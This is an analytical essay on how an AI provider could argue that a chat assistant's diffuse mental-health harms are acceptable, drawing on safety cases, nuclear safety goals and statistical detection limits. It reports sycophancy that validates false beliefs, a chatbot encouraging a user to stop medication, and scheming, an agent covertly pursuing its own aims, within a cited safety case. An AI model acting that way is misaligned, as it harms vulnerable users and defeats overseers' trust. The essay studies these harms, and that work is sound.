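# Bounding harm or showing adequate monitoring: two ways to argue that an AI system's diffuse societal harms are acceptable

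## What do the two claims say, and about which harms?

A company that runs an AI system may have to show a regulator, its own board or the public that the system is safe enough to keep running. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long made such arguments in what they call safety cases, usually about harms from distinct events such as crashes, fires and leaks. Some of the harms that people attribute to AI chatbots may instead affect a few users in every hundred thousand, or affect nearly everyone very slightly, and many of the people affected have other reasons to be unwell. To argue that such harms are acceptable, a provider can claim either that the total harm stays below a stated limit or that its monitoring and response would catch the harm and correct it in time.

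Take a general chat assistant with about a billion weekly users, which may worsen the mental health of some of them. Its provider might sign the following statement, an *outcome bound* (the figures in this statement and the next are invented):

> From 1 January to 31 December, use of the assistant will cause no more than 100,000 additional cases of mental illness serious enough to need treatment, among the one billion people who use it in a typical week. We are 95% confident of this.

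Or it might sign a *process-adequacy claim*:

> Every day we will screen a random sample of conversations for signs of delusion, mania, suicidal intent and emotional dependence. Every three months we will survey 50,000 users about their mental health. If any measure passes its alert level, the head of user safety will decide within three days whether to act, and may withdraw the model without further approval. A fix will reach all users within fourteen days of that decision. These arrangements are good enough to find serious harm and correct it in time.

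The outcome bound allows one added case for every 10,000 users. Its truth depends only on how many cases the assistant causes, so 150,000 cases would make it false even if the provider was diligent, and zero would make it true even if nobody was monitoring. The process-adequacy claim depends on the monitoring itself. If a provider had no alarm system, its claim to have an adequate one would be false even if the year passed without harm. Most of the process-adequacy statement lists duties that an auditor could check from records. Only the last sentence claims that these duties are enough, which is the hard part to support.

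### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The British nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025), and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The idea was that the regulator should set the goal and the operator, who knows the system best, should argue that the system meets it.

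A safety case splits one broad claim into narrower ones until a test, measurement or inspection can support each of them. The results are the evidence, and the argument explains why those results, if sound, make the broad claim true. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and raise the alarm within three hours of a fire starting. Tests on images can show whether the network reaches 95%, but not whether that is enough to keep people safe, which the argument has to explain.

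Buhl and colleagues add that a system counts as unsafe by default until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. A provider therefore cannot rely on the absence of proven harm. The format has critics, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. They also concede that it can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found.

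"Safe enough" implies a *tolerance*, the amount of harm that someone has judged acceptable. In the outcome bound, the tolerance is 100,000. In the process-adequacy claim, it depends on the words "serious" and "in time", which mean little until the provider says how much harm may occur before the fix arrives. No formula determines the tolerance. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that the decision involves value judgements that vary by industry and application. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, similarly notes that schools and hospitals would accept very different levels of harm. This makes it hard to set a single tolerance for a general assistant, which people use for both homework and medical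 worries.

"Additional" harm is measured against a *baseline*, the amount of the harm that would have occurred without the system. The designers of the wildfire detector used the existing alert service as their baseline and capped false alarms at its average rate of 52 a month. No comparable record exists to provide a baseline for a billion people's mental health.

Using a baseline also leaves it unclear whether the outcome bound covers the net change in harm or everyone harmed, which a careful provider would specify. Suppose the assistant makes 300,000 people ill and keeps 250,000 others well. The number of sick people rises by 50,000, so the bound holds for the net change but is far exceeded if it covers everyone harmed. Habli and colleagues would not accept the net figure alone, since their argument includes the claim that no group bears a system's risk without sharing in its benefit.

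### Three diffuse harms

*Diffuse harm* is spread over many people and is small or rare for each of them. It also has other causes, so single cases can seldom be traced to the system. The literature on systemic risk covers much of the same harm. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic documents in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that systemic risks usually build up gradually, more like climate change than like an accident. Safety cases for advanced AI have mostly addressed other kinds of harm. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a system is unacceptable if it has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. An assistant that contributed to several thousand separate deaths would meet this standard, because no single event would have killed that many people.

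Diffuse harms differ a good deal among themselves, mainly in how fast they start and how much of the damage a fix undoes.

The quickest of these harms is a sudden rise in flattering answers, when a provider ships an update and the assistant starts agreeing with its users more than before. Researchers call this sycophancy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving answers that match a user's stated preferences at the expense of accuracy. Standard tests may not reveal it. The report cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, while scoring about the same as other models on benchmarks. Once the provider notices, it can stop the flattery by restoring the old model, but what people did because of the answers is harder to undo. *Between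 Search and Platform* (2026), a legal analysis of ChatGPT, recounts a New York Times investigation of a vulnerable user whom ChatGPT encouraged to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine.

Emotional dependence grows slowly, so it may never cause a sudden jump in any measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, some studies associate heavy use of companion chatbots with loneliness and reduced contact with other people, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Correcting dependence is also risky, because users who are attached to an AI companion report significant distress when its behaviour changes, according to the review of earlier research in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025). A provider that discovers widespread dependence and abruptly makes the assistant colder may hurt the people it means to protect.

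The slowest case is a lasting narrowing of what people read and believe. If a billion people take their summaries, reading suggestions and draft sentences from one assistant, their sources and opinions might converge. There is little direct evidence for this. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. A writing task is weak evidence about a whole society, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea that individual effects could add up to broad societal ones highly speculative. Uuk and colleagues list changes to norms and relationships that may be impossible to reverse, but they record what academics have proposed without judging how plausible it is. Withdrawing the model would not undo the narrowing if it did happen, so a promise to detect and correct, which suits flattery best, offers very little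 here.

### Why the provider cannot simply count the cases

The provider has a record of every conversation but almost no record of what happens afterwards, because a user who stops sleeping, loses a job or enters hospital does so away from the product. Transcripts are a poor substitute for a record of these outcomes. Morrin and co-authors (2026), writing in *JMIR Mental Health*, point out that similar language can reflect very different states of mind. They also note that the relationship between the symptoms people express and the harm that follows is not linear, so doubling the number of alarming messages need not double the number of people who fall ill. They propose that consenting users donate transcripts for researchers to link to health outcomes.

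Even with perfect medical records, the provider would struggle to say which illnesses the assistant caused. Bengio and colleagues report that existing vulnerabilities tend to lead to heavier use. Heavy users would then be less healthy than light users even if the assistant had no effect on anyone, and anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute earlier illnesses to the assistant. The provider could also miss harm to a few fragile people among the many who were already struggling.

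Case reports do not fill the gap. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts, gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. They frequently described delusional beliefs, a chatbot that seemed to validate them, and intensive use. The accounts are useful for learning what to look for, but respondents selected themselves because they believed a chatbot had done harm, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are. It also has no comparison group from which to estimate a baseline. Unemployment, a pandemic or a change in how doctors diagnose could each shift that baseline during the year the outcome bound covers.

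Each company also sees only part of a person's digital life. Someone might confide in two assistants and spend the evening on social media. If that person becomes ill, each company can blame the others, and each may be partly right.

Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but they also say that systematic studies are lacking. Under the safety-case default, the provider must still make its argument. They also observe that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so the provider, which has the best data, has limited reason to look for these harms.

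### Claims about the product, the process and the outcome

The provider cannot count cases, so it will be tempted to make claims about things it can count. A *product claim* describes how the system behaves, such as that fewer than one reply in 100,000 affirms a delusion. A *process claim* describes what people do, such as screening conversations every day. An *outcome claim* describes what happens to users.

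A product can rarely affirm delusions and still harm many people. If each of a billion users receives ten replies a week, and one reply in 100,000 affirms a delusion, users receive 100,000 such replies every week. These could make ten people ill or ten thousand, depending on who receives them and what those people do next, which the rate doesn't measure. For the same reason, OpenAI's published rates of users who show signs of distress don't measure how many people its product has harmed.

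Product claims are more convincing where people understand how the behaviour causes injury. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The first version recommended a large, sudden change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed the training objective and the inputs, the figure fell to 8%. Doctors know that abrupt dose changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure, so the drop is decent evidence of lower risk, and the clinicians' 3% serves as a baseline. Flattering replies have no established path to illness and no agreed human rate for comparison.

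An ordinary process claim, such as "we screen conversations daily", describes an activity. A process-adequacy claim, such as "our screening finds serious harm in time to correct it", adds that the activity achieves a result, and that result might not occur. This difference matters because Buhl and colleagues hold that a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes.

### Whether such harms belong in a safety case

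Safety engineers disagree about whether these arguments count as safety arguments. Their field has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose adding psychological harm, which they define broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They cite social media as a precedent, since Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already defines harm as physical or psychological. They explain that their broad definition does not make every frustrating chatbot unsafe, because a system is unsafe only when the risk of harm is unacceptable.

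Fearnley and colleagues do not extend safety to systemic harms, which affect communities and institutions. They doubt that safety engineers could identify or evaluate such harms with existing methods, because the harms are indirect and slow and depend on politics, culture and the economy. On this view, flattery and dependence are safety problems where they cause distress, but the narrowing of belief mostly is not.

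Psychological and systemic harm are not sharply separate. Dependence is a psychological harm, but like systemic harm it develops slowly and has outside causes. To show that psychological harm is tractable, Fearnley and colleagues use a bow-tie diagram, which places one undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with controls in between. Their event is a toxic reply, which fits the diagram well, but dependence that builds over many pleasant conversations has no obvious event to put in the middle. Their practical objection to including systemic harm therefore also applies to much of the psychological harm they want to include.

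Others worry that the word "safety" is being stretched too far. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had extended the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the American agency for workplace safety to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli quote both men and call the stretching concept creep, a term from psychology for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. They don't judge whether it is progress or decline. They think a wider scope could improve safety cases, because authors would have to name the harms they considered and say for whom the risk is acceptable, but it could also make "safety" too broad to guide anyone's work.

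Habli and colleagues' BIG argument partly avoids the dispute by placing the safety case inside a larger ethical argument that also covers benefits, fairness and human autonomy. A provider could then answer for a narrowing of belief under autonomy without calling it a safety failure. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) instead want dedicated safety frameworks for cumulative, relational and identity-level effects.

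*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that some published definitions for AI safety cases leave out the psychological effects of sycophancy to concentrate on other hazards. It raises the question of who should decide which hazards count if a regulator is to evaluate the case. European Union legislators have already decided part of this. *Between Search and Platform* notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, includes serious consequences for a person's mental well-being among its systemic risks. A provider subject to the Act's duties on systemic risk has to address its users' mental health whether or not engineers would consider it a safety issue.

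## What would a provider have to show to bound an aggregate harm?

Nobody can know exactly how many people a system will make ill, so an outcome bound has to be a claim about probability:

P(H > B) ≤ α

Here H is the added harm in the stated population and period, B is the tolerance, and α is the chance of being wrong that the provider accepts. In the invented statement for the chat assistant, B is 100,000 cases in a year and α is 5%. H is itself a difference:

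H = H₁ − H₀

H₁ is the number of users who fall ill during the year with the assistant running, and H₀ is the baseline.

Nobody can observe H₀, because the same people can't live through the same year twice, so the provider has to estimate it, and α has to cover the error in the estimate. Random variation adds very little at this scale. If the assistant gave each of a billion users an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of illness, the yearly total would usually land within about 600 of 100,000. The main uncertainty is the rate itself, which could be quite different from 1 in 10,000.

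The baseline also depends on the alternative, which could be no assistant at all, a competitor's assistant or last year's version. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients to show how much this choice can matter. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues instead compare each treatment with every available alternative. By that measure, the first harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived on the second, and the second harms 20%. They reject "no treatment" as the standard because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. By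 the same reasoning, a provider that could have released a safer assistant should not compare its product only with a world without chatbots.

### Multiplying from users to cases

Since the provider can't subtract one observed total from another, it can try to build the harm up from parts:

H = U × e × m × c

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| U | People who use the assistant in a week | 1 billion |
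| e | Share of them who have a conversation that could do serious harm if the assistant handled it badly | 1 in 1,000 |
| m | Share of those conversations that the assistant handles badly | 1% to 10% |
| c | Chance that a badly handled conversation causes an illness that would not otherwise have occurred | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 |

These values give a million risky conversations a week, of which the assistant handles between 10,000 and 100,000 badly. At the low end, 10,000 bad conversations, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing illness, lead to 0.1 cases a week. At the high end, 100,000 bad conversations, each with a 1 in 100 chance, lead to 1,000 cases a week.

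The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, with a factor of 10 coming from uncertainty about the handling rate and a factor of 1,000 from uncertainty about the causal chance. If the provider graded enough conversations to learn that the handling rate was exactly 3%, the estimate would still run from 0.3 to 300 cases a week, and better grading couldn't narrow it any further.

A bound needs only the top of the range, which is a thousand cases a week, or 52,000 a year. That is well below the tolerance of 100,000, but the result depends on the ceiling of 1 in 100 for the causal chance, and that figure is invented. With the other factors at their highest values, the bound fails if more than about 1 in 52 badly handled conversations makes someone ill, so the provider would need evidence that the chance is lower than that. Showing this is easier than measuring the chance precisely, but transcripts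 alone aren't enough. Someone would have to follow users after such conversations and compare them with similar users who received better replies.

The same reasoning applies to the confidence level. Suppose the provider sets a cap on each uncertain factor and multiplies the caps to get its bound. The total can exceed the bound only if at least one factor exceeds its cap, so the chance of exceeding the bound is at most the sum of the chances of exceeding each cap. To reach 95% confidence overall, the provider could allow a 1% chance of error for the share exposed, 1% for the handling rate and 3% for the causal chance. If it could be only 80% sure of its cap on the causal chance, this method would support just 78% confidence in the whole claim, and better evidence on the other two factors could raise that to at most 80%.

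Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the same people are more exposed, worse served and easier to hurt. Suppose that 900,000 of the week's risky conversations involve fairly robust users. The assistant handles 1% of these badly, and each failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing illness. The other 100,000 involve fragile users, for whom the figures are 10% and 1 in 100. The assistant then causes about 101 cases a week, nearly all among the fragile users. A provider that multiplied the million conversations by the average failure rate (1.9%) and the average chance that a failure causes illness (0.109%) would predict 21. To avoid this, it has to measure the chance that a bad reply causes illness among the people who received one.

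The formula suits harms that begin with an identifiable bad reply, such as one that affirms a delusion. It suits emotional dependence much less well, because dependence can develop through conversations that no reviewer would call badly handled, and the estimate omits those. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 also treats each week as a separate risk, but many of the same people return, and the repetition itself may cause the harm.

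### How nuclear regulators limited a harm they could not count

The closest precedent comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh (2025), traces how the agency reached them. Early regulators relied on conservative assumptions and layers of protection, and did not quantify the remaining risk. A method for estimating the risk of the usual type of American reactor appeared only in 1975. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, official inquiries urged the agency to state its safety objectives more clearly.

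The Commission settled on two limits:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for new reactor designs sets a limit of two cancer deaths per million people a year for each plant.

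Nobody could verify this by counting deaths. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. A plant exactly at the limit would cause one extra cancer death every five years, while other causes of cancer killed about 1,000 people there. Much of the risk also comes from severe accidents that will probably never happen at that plant, so decades of normal cancer rates would be weak evidence about that risk.

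Engineers therefore calculate the risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often equipment failures and outside events would damage a reactor's core, how much radioactive material would escape and what it would do to people nearby. These assessments are too cumbersome for routine decisions about single plants, so the NRC's staff adopted two surrogates. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, should occur less than once in 100,000 years. The staff derived the second figure by using existing risk assessments to estimate how rare such releases had to be for the limit on prompt deaths to hold.

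An AI provider would like to do the same with its handling rate. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's billion users would develop a serious mental illness in a given year anyway. That makes 10 million cases, so a limit of a 0.1% increase would allow the assistant to add 10,000. If a badly handled conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a case, the assistant could handle at most 1.9% of its 52 million risky conversations a year badly. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it could handle all of them badly and cause only 520 cases. The provider can't derive a meaningful limit on bad replies until it knows much more about how they affect people.

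Nuclear engineers had far better models, but they also struggled to find a surrogate that matched the harm. The 1986 policy proposed, for further study, a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, but it did not define "large". The staff spent several years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health limits, and the Commission let them stop work on it.

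The safety goals are also weaker than an outcome bound in several ways. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, observed in 1985 that the cancer limit restricts the risk to each individual, however many people are affected. This matters little around one power station, but an annual risk of two in a million across a billion people would mean 2,000 deaths a year. The committee's own trial proposal of 1980 did limit total deaths. It would have rejected a nuclear plant expected to cause more than ten delayed cancer deaths per ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it set a goal of fewer than two. Estimates for pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity ranged from 10 to 200 deaths. The final policy had no numerical limit on total deaths and stated only that nuclear power's risks to society should be comparable to or lower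 than those of competing ways to generate electricity.

The NRC also compares average estimates with its goals, whereas the provider claims with 95% confidence that the total will stay below the limit. In 1990 the Commission reported that a sample of plants did better than the health limits required, but it refused to make meeting numerical risk objectives a condition for a licence because the calculations were too uncertain. Plants had to comply with ordinary regulations, and the staff used the safety goals to judge whether those regulations were good enough.

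The Commission's numerical goals left out some risks. It omitted sabotage from the 1983 version because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It later declined to add a goal for contaminated land, after the staff warned that the available models were weak. The advisory committee wanted an objective for how well people run a plant, but nobody had developed one, and the Commission called the quality of operation a major source of uncertainty. A provider that could bound only the measurable part of its harm would likewise need to state plainly what it had left out.

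### Very small exposures and very large populations

A risk that is tiny for each person can still produce an alarming total across a billion people. Radiation experts have long disputed whether such totals mean anything. Many countries build the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) into their radiation rules. The ICRP uses collective dose, which is the sum of the doses that everyone in a group receives. Its general recommendations (ICRP, 2007) warn against using collective dose to calculate cancer deaths when each person's dose is trivial.

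ICRP puts the lifetime risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, the unit of dose. If a billion people each received a millionth of a sievert, their collective dose would be 1,000 sieverts, and multiplying by 5% would give 50 deaths. But nobody has observed that a millionth of a sievert causes cancer. The 5% comes from effects at much higher doses, and the calculation assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose. ICRP accepts that assumption as a cautious basis for protecting people, but objects to presenting the resulting deaths as a forecast, partly because others tend to drop the caveats when they quote the number.

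The warning applies only partly to a chat assistant. The worked estimate covers a small group who may have been seriously affected; most users have no risky conversations. If researchers had measured the chance that the assistant causes harm in people like those in the group, the provider could multiply that chance by the size of the group, without extrapolating from large exposures to tiny ones. Drug regulators do the same when they multiply the number of patients by the rate of a rare side effect.

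The warning applies fully to harms that might affect every user slightly. Suppose a study found that using the assistant for five hours a day raised a person's yearly chance of illness by 1 in 100. If the risk were proportional to use, three minutes a day would raise it by 1 in 10,000, and a billion such users would suffer 100,000 extra cases a year, which is exactly the tolerance. The true number could be zero, if three minutes a day harms nobody, or higher than 100,000, if a few brief conversations are enough to upset a fragile person. Proportional scaling therefore gives neither a forecast nor a reliable ceiling, and a provider that relied on it would have to defend the assumption that risk is proportional to use.

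ICRP's caution does not justify treating small exposures as harmless. ICRP (2021) still considers collective dose a valuable tool for optimising protection, which means choosing among ways to reduce exposure. An AI provider can likewise use its multiplication to compare versions of its assistant. If a new version handles 5% of risky conversations badly instead of 10%, it halves the number of cases whatever the causal chance is, provided that its remaining failures are no more damaging than the old ones. The provider can therefore have good evidence that one version is safer than another without knowing whether either meets the tolerance.

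### Dividing a limit among causes

Numerical limits have begun to appear in worked safety cases for AI, although for harms that are not diffuse. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

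Barrett and colleagues divide this limit among the possible causes. They allot 1 in 20,000 to harm from human malice and 1 in 20,000 to harm without malice. They split the second share equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims. The three shares add up to 1 in 10,000. This addition works only if every possible accident belongs to exactly one cause, so they assign mixed cases to the dominant one. They concede they have not tested this rule on accidents with several causes.

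Barrett and colleagues develop only the scheming branch and leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. A chat assistant that flatters a delusional user is making a mistake, so they do not work out the part that would matter most for diffuse harm. The scheming branch covers harm through both the robots' code and the company's other systems, but the claim about code already takes up the full 1 in 40,000, leaving none for the other systems. They acknowledge that the case is provisional. They wrote it to try out a method, and much of its evidence does not exist yet. Their own list of weaknesses notes that nobody derived the figure of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how confident anyone should be in it.

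A limit on the chance of an event also doesn't suit harm that keeps occurring at a low rate. Even at the low end of the range worked out for the assistant, 0.1 cases a week, there would be roughly a 73% chance of at least one case in any three months. A provider with a billion users could not promise to keep the chance of harming anyone to 1 in 10,000, so it has to limit the number of cases instead.

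A provider could divide a limit of 100,000 cases in much the same way, allowing 30,000 from affirmed delusions, 30,000 from dependence and 40,000 from everything else. If the cases from each cause stay within their share, the total stays within the limit, even when the causes are related. But each share needs its own evidence about how the assistant makes people ill, and "everything else" needs an argument that the provider has not overlooked a large source of harm. The NRC's advisory committee endorsed a sensible precaution, that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of a limit. A provider with one dominant and poorly understood harm would find that very hard to meet.

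### Who sets the tolerance, and whether benefits count

The advisory committee described choosing safety limits as mainly a social and political task. In the American nuclear case, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public and left the regulator to decide what that meant in practice. The regulator tried out its draft goals for two years before adopting them. It defended 0.1% as low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. The regulator chose this figure by judgement rather than deriving it, but it was a public body with legal authority and it gave its reasons.

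An AI provider has no such authority over the people its product may harm. It is also tempted to estimate the harm first and then set its tolerance slightly above the estimate. Buhl and colleagues say that when a developer relies on thresholds from its own safety framework, the safety case must justify those thresholds as well as show that the system meets them. Where the law sets no number, a provider could at least publish its tolerance before estimating the harm and invite outsiders to contest it. This would prevent the provider from fitting the tolerance to the estimate, but it would not give the provider the right to decide how much harm is acceptable.

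A single provider also can't tell how much harm the public should bear from all assistants together. If ten companies each allowed themselves 100,000 added cases, together they would allow a million. ICRP handles the equivalent problem by limiting both the radiation dose from a particular source and the dose a person receives from all regulated sources combined. Someone with a view of the whole market would have to set the combined limit for AI.

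The tolerance might also need two numbers, as in the advisory committee's 1980 proposal, which set an upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower goal. Operators also had to keep reducing risk wherever the cost was reasonable, tentatively up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death avoided. Similar rules for a chat assistant would remove the provider's incentive to stop improving it once the estimate fell just below 100,000.

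Even a well-chosen total may not show who bears the harm. If all 100,000 added cases occurred among a million users with a history of psychosis, each would face a 1 in 10 chance of illness, although the average across all users would still be 1 in 10,000. Beckers and colleagues propose naming in advance the groups that a policy should not burden disproportionately, then adding a penalty to the total harm if the average harm in any such group exceeds the general average by more than a set amount. A provider could more simply state a separate bound for each vulnerable group, but it would need health information that many users may not want to give.

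Whether the provider may subtract the illnesses its assistant prevents depends partly on how the harm is measured. Comparing illness rates in whole populations can show only the net change, H₁ − H₀. Multiplying from users to cases counts only the people whom bad replies make ill, not those whom good replies help. The two methods could therefore give very different answers about the same assistant without either being wrong.

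There is a strong ethical case against subtracting benefits from harms. Beckers and colleagues use the example of a hospital that could kill one healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. This would save four lives on net, but if harm is measured against everyone's current state of health, the hospital harms the man by killing him and would harm nobody by leaving him alone. They also argue that harm and benefit need not be measured from the same baseline, so a modest gain to one person may not count as a benefit even when an equal loss to another counts as a harm.

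Ignoring benefits would also be a mistake, because withdrawing an assistant that keeps many people well would leave some of them ill. The NRC's goals account for benefits by comparing nuclear power with other ways of producing the same electricity. Its usefulness therefore affects how much risk is tolerable, but the deaths it causes still count in full. A regulator could likewise tolerate more harm from an assistant that helps people who have no other care, if the provider proves the benefit with evidence as good as it needs for the harm.

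## How small a harm could population data reveal?

The most direct way to support an outcome bound would be to follow users and similar non-users for a year and count how many in each group fall ill. A provider that could do this would not need to estimate cases by multiplying the number of users by a series of uncertain factors. But every such comparison has a *detection limit*, the smallest added harm it would reliably reveal. For a rare outcome such as suicide, an assistant could cause more than a thousand deaths a year and stay below that limit.

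### When nobody in the sample falls ill

Suppose a provider follows 30,000 users for a year and finds no cases of some illness. The risk may not be zero, but a high risk would probably have produced at least one case. If each user independently has a chance p of falling ill, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the risk of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 30,000 users, the limit is about 1 in 10,000, which is the rate that the outcome bound allows.

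A provider could afford to study 30,000 people, but the rule only helps with outcomes that hardly ever occur without the product. If 1% of people develop a serious mental illness in a normal year, about 300 of the 30,000 users would fall ill anyway, so the provider would never observe zero cases.

Even when no cases have occurred, the data can fail to rule out a large increase in risk if the harm is normally very rare. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that might cause liver failure. Its developer follows 6,000 patients for six months and sees no cases. That makes 3,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year), so the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the drug could multiply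 the risk almost a hundredfold without contradicting the data.

Drug researchers deal with this by adding a comparison group. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers could recruit 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have capped the rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug, so they also followed patients who had not taken it.

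### Comparing users with non-users

Suicide is a grave harm that most rich countries record, so it is a natural outcome to test. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives an American rate of 14.4 per 100,000 people in 2024. Suppose the rate among non-users is 14 per 100,000 and researchers can find users who resemble them in every other way.

Researchers usually want a study to have 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually apply a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. Each group then needs about this many person-years:

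n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the yearly rate among non-users and r₁ is the rate among users. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power.

If the assistant raises the suicide rate by 10%, from 14 to 15.4 per 100,000, each group needs about 11.8 million person-years. Researchers would expect about 1,650 suicides among the non-users and 1,815 among the users, a gap of 165. The standard deviation of the gap due to chance is about 59, the square root of the total number of deaths. The expected gap is therefore 2.8 standard deviations, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

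The formula squares the difference between the rates, so a rise one tenth as large needs nearly 100 times as much data:

| True rise in users' suicide rate | Person-years in each group | Added deaths a year among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 170,000 | 168,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 84,000 |
| 10% | 11.8 million | 16,800 |
| 1% | 1.1 billion | 1,700 |

An assistant with 1.2 billion users, slightly more than in the running example, would have just enough users for one group of the 1% study in a year. Researchers would also need 1.1 billion similar people who did not use it. Frequent updates increase the number of people needed to study each version. If the provider replaced its model every three months, researchers would need 47 million users and 47 million non-users in that time to detect a 10% rise from a single version.

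Detecting a rise takes fewer people when the outcome is more common. An estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over, roughly 1% of that age group, reported attempting suicide in 2024, according to the CDC report *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. At that rate, detecting a 10% rise would take about 165,000 people in each comparison group, and detecting a 1% rise would take about 16 million in each.

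A 1% rise on a 1% baseline is one added case per 10,000 people, the same as the tolerance in the outcome bound. In its process-adequacy statement, the provider promised to survey 50,000 users every three months. Even if it also surveyed 50,000 similar non-users, and asked everyone about the past year, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 18 added cases per 10,000. Across a billion users, that would be 1.8 million cases, or 18 times the tolerance.

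Researchers can detect added deaths much more easily if they know who is most at risk. Suppose that all 1,700 added deaths occur among 12 million users whose normal suicide rate is 140 per 100,000, ten times the average. About 16,800 of these users would die by suicide anyway, so the added deaths are a 10% rise, which researchers could detect with 1.2 million person-years in each group being compared. Similarly, Hammad and colleagues recommend checking whether a drug's effect differs between kinds of patient, since an average can mask the difference. The provider would first have to identify the vulnerable users, and a reassuring result for them would not apply to anyone else.

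### What national statistics would show

National suicide counts cover everyone and cost the provider nothing. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 American suicides in 2024 and, on provisional data, 48,789 in 2025. This flat count does not by itself show that chatbots are safe, even though many people use them. A survey cited in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found that 52% of Americans use chatbots weekly.

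But if chatbots raised the suicide risk of that 52% by 1%, they would add only about 250 deaths a year. Chance can easily make the total number of suicides differ by as much as 600 between two years, even when the underlying risk doesn't change.

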